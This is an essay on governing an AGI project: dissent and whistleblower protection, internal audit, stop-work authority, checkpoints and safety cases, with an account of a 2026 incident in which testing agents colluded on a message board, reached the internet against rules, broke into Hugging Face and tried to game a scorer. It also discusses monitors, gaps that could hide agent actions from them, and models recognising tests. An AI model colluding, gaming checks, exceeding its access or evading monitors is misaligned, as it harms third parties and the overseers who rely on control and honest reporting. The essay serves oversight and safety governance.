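An employee who wants to remain anonymous can ask a surrogate to present their objection. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an AI project should offer surrogates too, because fear of retaliation has often stopped people from using dissent channels, and retaliation has sometimes occurred even though most agencies forbid it. A surrogate offers less protection in a secret project. If only four people have seen a test result, their manager can probably guess who objected to it.

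The process can also be slow. In 2013, Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and the commission rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a reasoned answer, but it took more than a year, and the plant kept running. An AI project could train and deploy a new model in that time, so its panel would need to decide within days. Engineers may also need the power to halt a training run while the panel considers their objection.

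### Who checks the safeguards and who estimates the risk

Internal auditors look for weaknesses that nobody has reported, unlike a dissent panel, which responds to complaints. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how this works in the Three Lines Model, which is common in banking. The teams that make a product are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists in areas such as risk and compliance help and challenge those teams. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

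The board needs auditors because most of its members work part-time and rely on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. If the risk officer reports that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, the auditors might ask:

- which dangerous abilities nobody tested;
- whether the people who built the model also ran or interpreted the tests;
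- whether the laboratory results predict what the model does in real use;
- whether the model could have recognised the tests and hidden what it can do.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have separate teams for internal audit and risk monitoring in a state-run project. The audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. The risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every major stage, including before training and before internal deployment, and forecast the risk several stages ahead.

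Neither team would decide how much risk to accept. The size of a risk is a factual question, but whether to accept it also depends on how people value what they might gain and lose. A manager who both estimates the risk and decides whether to accept it can avoid a difficult decision by changing the estimate. If the board's limit is a 1% chance of losing control and the honest estimate is 2%, it is much easier for the manager to find reasons why the true figure is 0.9% than to cancel the training run or ask the board to raise its limit.

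Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* commission, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

A 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also called for a clear distinction between assessing and managing risks. But it did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify separate teams, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch. Separation removes one source of bias but does not make the estimates accurate. Nobody has a reliable way to forecast an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously. The assessment team could build a track record by making predictions that can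 be checked within weeks, such as whether the next model will break out of a test environment.

Schuett warns that internal audit can delay a release by weeks or months, that senior managers can find informal ways to influence it, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Uncoordinated reports from several groups may also overwhelm the board, so he wants the groups to use the same terms and combine their findings where they can.

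A government project could have its own inspector general, an official with the legal power to examine an agency's records and issue subpoenas. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special office with AI expertise, like the one that monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan. However, the defence secretary can block an audit by the defence department's inspector general on national security grounds, but Congress must be told. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

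### What developers have adopted since 2023

Many of these practices already had wide support among specialists in 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May. A majority supported each of the 50 practices listed in the survey except one. About 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models.

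The organisers chose whom to invite, so the results do not represent AI researchers in general. It is also easier to agree with a one-line statement than to fund the practice it describes. Respondents at the AI companies supported the practices more, on average, than those at universities, although their employers had not yet adopted many of them. About a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, the ordinary corporate practice of managing all of a company's risks together.

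Since then, the largest developers have made dangerous-capability tests routine and published safety frameworks, as 16 companies promised to do in May 2024. They have also begun to host embedded evaluators. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried scrutiny between developers, one of the least popular ideas in the survey, by testing each other's models.

In a paper he last revised in 2024, Schuett found no public sign that the leading developers had an internal audit function. As listed companies, Alphabet and Meta do have internal auditors, but such departments traditionally concentrate on finance. Anthropic has a team that tries to show how its alignment methods could fail, which is closer to what Schuett wants. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also let staff report breaches anonymously, and provided a route to the board for reports about the officer in charge of the policy.

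### Protecting people who speak up

An employer can punish dissent effectively without firing anyone. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

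Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Colleagues who don't know which account is true may still decide to keep quiet.

Three existing laws and one bill would matter most to an American project:

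| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | What counts as a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most federal employees, but not those of intelligence agencies | Anyone, if the information is not secret; otherwise mainly inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel | A "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety |
| Federal contractor law (2013, permanent since 2016) | Contractors' employees, except on intelligence work | Congress, inspectors general, certain other officials, courts and their employer | The same |
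| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of leading developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company who can act | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former AI workers | Congress, the Justice Department and their employer | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

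**Who may be told.** An employee of a classified project who gives secrets to a newspaper has no protection under these laws and may go to prison. The official routes can also fail. In August 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found it credible and urgent, which gave the director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. The director withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". The inspector general then told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed. Trump dismissed him the following April.

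That definition also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A project's leaders could easily describe a dispute over whether a model was safe enough to deploy as a policy disagreement.

Congress may also find it harder to get information from companies. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

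**What counts as a danger.** In 2003, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that her force had too few officers to keep people safe. The government dismissed her the next year, and she won her job back only in 2011. To decide whether a reported danger qualifies for protection, courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An engineer worried about a misaligned model can usually judge only the seriousness with any confidence. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are less worried, because courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before someone may report it.

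**Whether contractors are covered.** A state-scale project would probably employ many of its engineers through contractors, so the exception for intelligence work is important. A different law covers intelligence contractors, but it limits whom they may report concerns to. An engineer's rights could therefore depend on whether the government put the project in the Energy Department or an intelligence agency. The Senate took up a bill, S. 874, to protect contractors when a federal employee orders retaliation against them, according to the Congressional Record.

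Officials can also withdraw someone's security clearance, which in a classified project amounts to dismissal. The law forbids them to do this as a reprisal, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that outside bodies generally cannot review the merits of a clearance decision.

California's SB 53, which was written for AI companies, requires the largest developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the response, and inform the company's directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment even without the report.

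The law's coverage is narrow, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The special protection applies only to employees whose work involves critical safety risks, so it could exclude a data-centre technician who notices someone copying the weights. The law does not cover contractors and, like other state laws, would probably not bind a federal project.

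The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It covers dangers to the public and security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. Sources disagree about whether the bill as introduced protects independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it does, while Sayidali and colleagues present this protection as an improvement in a later version.

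That version is an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026. The House passed its own defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

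The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, could change California's whistleblower protections. It contains its own whistleblower provisions and, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, would replace state safety laws for the most advanced AI, including California's, with federal rules.

A project could offer better protection without waiting for Congress. Its contracts could ban non-disparagement agreements, give contractors the same rights as employees, and allow employees, contractors and external critics to take any concern to named outsiders with security clearance. They could also let staff keep their pay and access while an independent investigator examines a claim of retaliation. A company could enforce these terms against a manager who broke them, but an employee on a government project may have to enforce them against the president.

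## Stopping work and learning from incidents

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run immediately, because legal protection for an engineer who reports a danger does not stop the run.

### Who can stop a run

The engineer would contact one designated person, who would stop the model. Senior staff would take turns in this role. Whoever held the role would not interact with the model, so that it could not persuade them to leave it running.

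Within an hour, the engineer would send a written justification to the project's auditors and risk monitors. If they thought the threat was credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch would hear about it within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide when to restart.

The president could also order a halt, for example if a rival state threatened war over the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centre cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch, so the president's order would go through the same designated person. That makes this person a single point of failure, so it would be safer to have two people on duty in different places, either of whom could stop the run alone. This is the reverse of the two-person rule for copying the weights, which should take several people.

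Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea partly from Toyota, whose assembly workers can pull a cord when they see a fault. At many Toyota plants, the cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem isn't solved by the time the car reaches the end of the work station. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and workers can use the cord often without anyone treating it as a crisis. An AI project would want its staff to raise problems just as readily, but it should stop the run before investigating, because a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in the meantime.

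Many construction and manufacturing firms have stop-work authority, which lets employees refuse dangerous work without punishment. American law protects a narrower right. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld the rule that protected their refusal. This right covers only an employee's own work, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, so an AI engineer who used it would not stop the model from running.

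### Could a saboteur abuse the power?

A foreign agent or a disgruntled employee could halt runs to slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk and relies on senior approval, required for halts longer than about an hour, to limit it. If someone forced a one-hour halt every day, the project would lose about 4% of its training time, plus the time to restart from the last saved copy. They would also have to give their name and a reason each time, so they would probably be stopped soon. An agent with that much access could do more damage by stealing the weights.

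Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker version, in which staff can only request a halt and the auditors or risk monitors must quickly review the request. Its safety depends on how fast things can go wrong. Some researchers think an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, so she thinks the most cautious policy is to let everyone halt a run.

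Requests to stop work can be slow, and reviewers may also examine a genuine warning and decide that the work can continue, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose that a one-day halt costs $20 million, which is roughly the price of renting 200,000 AI chips at $4 an hour each. It might avert a loss of $1 trillion. If *p* is the chance that the halt averts the loss, halting pays when

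*p* × $1 trillion > $20 million

so *p* must exceed 1 in 50,000. The threshold rises with the length of the halt:

| Length of halt | Cost | Halting pays if the chance of averting the loss exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| One hour | $0.8 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| One day | $20 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Two weeks | $280 million | about 1 in 3,600 |
| Six months | $3.65 billion | about 1 in 270 |

This is a good argument for letting a junior engineer stop a run for an hour on a suspicion, but requiring more evidence for a long pause. It also means a project can afford many false alarms. A hundred one-day halts a year would cost $2 billion, which would be worthwhile if together they cut the annual chance of the trillion-dollar loss by more than 0.2 percentage points.

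The relevant probability is the chance that a halt prevents the disaster, which may be much smaller than the chance of the disaster itself. For example, a halt at the original data centre will not stop a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. A long pause can also create danger. If a six-month delay made a less careful rival one percentage point more likely to cause the same loss, it would add $10 billion to the expected cost and raise the threshold to about 1 in 73.

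The result also depends on whose losses count. A company whose owners could lose at most $100 billion might consider only those losses and set its threshold for a one-day halt at 1 in 5,000. That is ten times higher than it should be if everyone else's losses count too.

Nobody can tell from a strange log entry whether the risk is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500,000. The loss in the formula is also so large that a nervous engineer could use it to justify halting almost anything. The calculation is therefore more useful for setting rules in advance than for settling a dispute during an incident. A project could allow an hour's halt for any specific, recorded observation, and extend it only if the investigation finds further evidence.

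### Why people keep going

On 6 July 1988, an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, in a disaster that killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared pipelines with it. Their managers could see or had heard about the fire, but went on pumping while Piper Alpha burned. They were reluctant to shut down production because they did not know how bad the fire was, and an unnecessary shutdown would have been expensive.

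Raymond Arnold's essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) explains why an AI company may behave the same way. It examines a common plan in which developers use weak AI to help align stronger AI, and pause if the next model looks too dangerous. Arnold thinks the plan needs everyone with power, including leading engineers, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs, and that otherwise the company will in effect build the dangerous system.

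He expects several obstacles to pausing. The signs of danger will be subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan. A manager who calls a pause has hundreds of people waiting for instructions when she most needs time to think. If she tells them to find something useful to do, they may carry on making the model more capable. Staff who do not know the plan for a pause may fear for their jobs and press her to restart. Researchers who disagree can leave and continue the work at a less careful company.

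Changing such a culture is slow. Arnold cites Genesis Health System, a group of five hospitals that reported reducing serious safety failures over about eight years, though he is not sure he believes the figures. Hospitals also have an easier task than AI developers, because their staff can see when a patient has been harmed.

Arnold argues that this kind of organisational work must be among a company's top three priorities, not just its top seven. He admits that he may not persuade anyone who lacks his experience of trying to change organisations, and his essay offers little other evidence for the claim. But part of the remedy takes few resources, since a project can write down beforehand what each team will do during a pause and promise that nobody will lose pay because of it.

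Repeated small failures also make people less alert. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of *Challenger*. Each flight that survived damaged seals made the next damaged seal seem more acceptable. AI models cheat on tests so often that an engineer could easily mistake a dangerous case for another routine one.

### Checkpoints

A halt that depends on somebody noticing trouble will miss any trouble that nobody notices. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also proposes points at which work stops automatically unless a supermajority of the board votes to continue:

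- before the initial training run, once the plans are final;
- after initial training, but before the later training that improves the model and adds safety features;
- before the project uses the model internally, with separate approval for different uses if necessary;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

A project should add another checkpoint before tests that switch off a model's safeguards. Developers run these tests to find out what a model can do at its worst. The tests are dangerous in themselves, which is easy to forget because they seem like part of the safety work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one such test.

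The board also needs tripwires, which are capabilities or events defined in advance that oblige the project to report, add safeguards or stop. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a wide gap between the level at which staff must report a capability and the level at which work must stop, so that the board has time to prepare. She would also see it as a reason to pause if the project cannot develop tests good enough to detect when a capability becomes dangerous.

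### What a safety case must contain

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case. If the team could not show that the next step was safe enough, work would stay stopped, even if nobody had shown that the step was dangerous.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case covers a system only in a given context. A model that is safe in a sealed network may not be safe on the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody must first decide what risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse assigns that decision to the board. She cites nuclear power, where American regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

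Suppose a team wants to let a model write code inside the project for six months. Its safety case might claim that:

1. the model cannot reach anything outside the isolated network;
2. if it tries, a monitor will raise the alarm within minutes;
3. staff will then stop it before it succeeds.

The team needs evidence for each claim, for example attempted break-outs for the first, planted misbehaviour for the second and unannounced drills for the third. It should also state what would invalidate the case, such as new tools or further training. Hastings-Woodhouse would add an emergency plan for dangers that appear after approval.

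Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases after Piper Alpha, but a document can satisfy such a rule without making anyone safer. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. An official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". A competent reader who checked the list of hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished.

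### Why a safety case may be impossible

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort arguments for a model's safety into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that a credible AI adviser considers it safe.

The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest to test, but it fails once the model becomes capable enough. Developers who rely on control then have to show that the model cannot defeat its containment, which also gets harder as models get better at hacking. To argue that the model can be trusted, developers need to know what it would do when it has a real chance to cause harm, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of this if the model can recognise them. Developers who rely on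 an AI adviser still need a reason to trust the adviser.

More testing does not solve this. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and a model that behaves well only in tests could pass all three million.

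Hastings-Woodhouse writes that thoroughly understanding a model's internal workings or mathematically proving that it is safe might do better, but neither method is ready for very advanced models. She concludes that it may be impossible to make a watertight case for such a model's safety before it can be trained, and that pauses are therefore likely to be necessary. Anthropic once accepted something similar when it pledged to pause, but it has since withdrawn the pledge.

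This rule could stop the project for years while rivals continue, which would tempt leaders to call a weak safety case sufficient. Without the rule, however, they could take the same risk without having to say so. If the board decides that the danger from a rival justifies going ahead, it should still record that the safety case failed and that it is accepting the risk. A later reviewer can then judge the decision, and nobody inside the project will mistake the approval for evidence that the model is safe.

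### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. Many copies of the models worked as agents. Each had a separate task and was supposed to work alone without the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

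They eventually broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. They also tried to satisfy a check they believed the test's scorer would make. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
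|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no halt |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July |
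| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to connect the agents to the break-in | They stopped the ExploitGym tests and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | Staff looked for other copies of the research model | They shut down the model family and locked its weights, but found one more running version on 29 July |

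The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff had decided not to stop the test. The responders in June had known about the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage in July did not realise it existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

In early July, the responders treated the problem as a break-in. They sensibly closed the gaps they knew about, but the agents were still willing to look for new ones. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. A safety case for restarting would have had to explain why the agents would not try again.

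OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, which differ slightly about the early signs. The technical report says that with hindsight some of these signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says that they "should have". The blog post is more candid, and the timeline supports its wording.

Stopping the work also took several days. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July, and it found the remaining version four days after that. A project should keep a list of every running copy of a model and practise shutting them all down.

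### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read its models' reasoning and actions during training and tests that involve tools. Serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff at any hour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, the on-call staff had continued because they saw no need to stop.

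The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the models it watches use. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the activity. According to Greenblatt's summary of the outside investigation, the agents needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across all of ExploitGym. An hour may be too long for faster models, and OpenAI is working on systems that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

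OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. People at OpenAI had also received a relevant alert two weeks before the break-in, so better detection would have helped only if the person who answered the alert had also stopped the test.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Employees' reports will go through the same process as the monitors' alerts. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, by contrast, would let any employee halt a run and would keep final decisions further from management. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board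 oversees the decisions.

### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be extremely capable at hacking. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and had not restarted it by 26 August. During the pause, it moved staff to security and alignment. Arnold thinks companies need plans of this kind.

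OpenAI then restored each kind of work separately, starting with safety and alignment research. Restarting in stages lets a project test its new safeguards before everything depends on them. It also means a pause can end gradually, without anyone having to justify the whole decision at any one point.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, which it had not done after similar access in May. This was a real change in the company's response, though the evidence is a single case.

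OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had lasted 11 days, so it began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If that date is correct, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing, but the date may be a misprint for 20 September.

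Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents got out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

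This restart was far more demanding than the one in July, when the tests resumed two days after responders found the agents in control of an internal service. But OpenAI chose the conditions and decided it had met them, and the public learned about the restart three weeks later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not checked the fixes, and a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could have required them to do so before training resumed.

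A project can also test new safeguards against its own past failures. After a model designed for long tasks took unwanted actions inside OpenAI, the company replayed some of those situations with a new monitor in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. Passing such a test is a reasonable minimum condition for ending a pause, but the test covers only failures that have already happened.

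### Who investigates an incident

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during a total of six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, while the scope of the investigators' full online report is 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the signs that staff noticed in May or the shutdown after 19 July. The investigation also focused on the agents, so the public account of why people did not stop them comes mainly from OpenAI.

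A reader of the investigation on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these restrictive terms, and wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American air accidents. The NTSB can demand evidence, and the airline and manufacturer contribute expertise, but the NTSB writes the conclusions. It cannot punish anyone, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide their mistakes.

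METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what led the agents to act as they did and how training produced that behaviour. METR would ideally have independent researchers do this, or at least review the work. A state-scale project should let these researchers examine its managers' decisions too.

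Incidents that cause no damage are especially worth sharing. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The United States then set up a confidential system through which pilots can report their own errors with some protection from penalties. NASA runs the system instead of the aviation regulator.

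AI developers have no equivalent, and in 2026 each decided for itself when to disclose incidents. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. Google notified the three companies Gemini had hacked but waited about four months to tell the public. Anthropic found its own cases only by reviewing old test runs. OpenAI learned about the accident at the contractor Irregular from Irregular itself, on 29 July. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity more widely, and The Straits Times reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

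California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law mainly defines these as incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would have been reportable only if it qualified as this kind of deception. A reporting rule for a state-scale project should cover any case in which a model gets past a safeguard, even if it causes no harm, and should require the project to warn other developers who use the same safeguard.

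## How the requirements rise with capability and stakes

Safeguards that are good enough for one model may be far too weak for its successor. A project that strengthens them only after an incident will always have safeguards suited to its previous model, so it should decide in advance how strict each practice must become, and when.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky sets the most demanding standard. He judges a project on six dimensions:

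- **Trustworthy command:** who controls the technology, both legally and in practice.
- **Research closure:** whether the project can keep its ideas from spreading.
- **Operational security:** whether it can stop theft.
- **Commitment to the common good:** whether leaders and staff would use AGI for everyone's benefit.
- **Alignment mindset:** whether everyone expects alignment to be hard and dangerous, and someone able to invent new methods leads the technical work.
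- **Resources:** whether the project can stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

He grades each dimension as token, improving, adequate or excellent, but treats anything below adequate as a failure. For three of the dimensions, the steps up to adequate are:

| Grade | Command | Closure | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Nobody in control opposes the idea of aligning AGI or wants to put one in every household | Staff accept that some ideas stay secret, and a researcher can decline to publish at some personal cost | Strangers cannot wander through the building |
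| Improving | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment, instead of the board | With the leaders' approval, a closed group keeps its work from everyone else | The project encrypts its files, and the closed group signs non-disclosure agreements |
| Adequate | The whole board understands the danger, and lets technical leaders prepare to erase the AI if the board ever tries to publish it | Everyone agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know | Staff pass clearance-style checks, guards watch an isolated server room, and a major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |

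Adequate security on this scale is close to RAND's fourth level. Yudkowsky doubts that a project should try for excellent command or security. Excellent command would mean that no authority could step in and undo the safety measures, and excellent security would be military-grade. He cannot see how to pursue either without making things worse, partly because whoever supplied the soldiers might not be fit to command the project. A state-scale project has this problem from the start.

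The provision for erasing the AI is also risky. It protects against a reckless board, but it gives a few technical leaders a veto over everyone else, including a board Congress created to restrain them.

### What happens when projects merge

Yudkowsky argues that a merged project takes the grade of its weaker partner. If a fully closed project joins one that has only a closed group, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation. If one project screens its staff and the other relies on non-disclosure agreements, the merged project will have unscreened staff.

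Suppose a project has 200 screened staff, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking its secrets. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%. The project then merges with another that has 300 unscreened staff, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking. If all 500 can see the same files, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 82%.

Yudkowsky says that similar remarks apply to the other dimensions, but resources are an exception, because two projects can pool their chips and researchers. The weaker grade need not be permanent, because a government that merged several companies could keep their networks and buildings separate until the least secure company had caught up. That would delay the benefits of merging, so leaders in a hurry would be tempted to connect everything on the first day.

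### How much depends on pessimism about alignment

Yudkowsky expected a project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet use safely, but that a thief could make catastrophically dangerous by removing its safeguards. He set such high standards for closure and security because any leak in that year could be fatal. He also expected the project to need the year for alignment work, so it would have to be far ahead of its competitors.

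His colleagues at MIRI similarly expected in 2017 that most approaches to AGI could not be made safe later without delays of several years. They wanted developers to be able to account for all the advanced computation in their systems, much as engineers can explain why secure software has no unforeseen weaknesses. Nobody can do this for today's leading models, so no current project could meet this requirement, however well it is run.

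If alignment turned out to be easy, a project would have much less need for a one-year lead, or for a technical leader with almost unlimited authority. It would still need to protect its model from theft, because a thief could use it to attack hospitals or power grids. Trustworthy command would matter even more, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners is a better tool for a coup. The rule about mergers does not depend on alignment.

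Yudkowsky's grades describe a project that is about to have AGI, so they give little guidance on when an ordinary AI company should start screening its staff or isolating its servers.

### Three kinds of trigger

**Fixed dates** are simple and leave little room for dispute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush them (Anthropic, 2026). But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how fast models improve. If the length of tasks a model can do doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests six months apart. If it starts doubling every two months, it grows eightfold.

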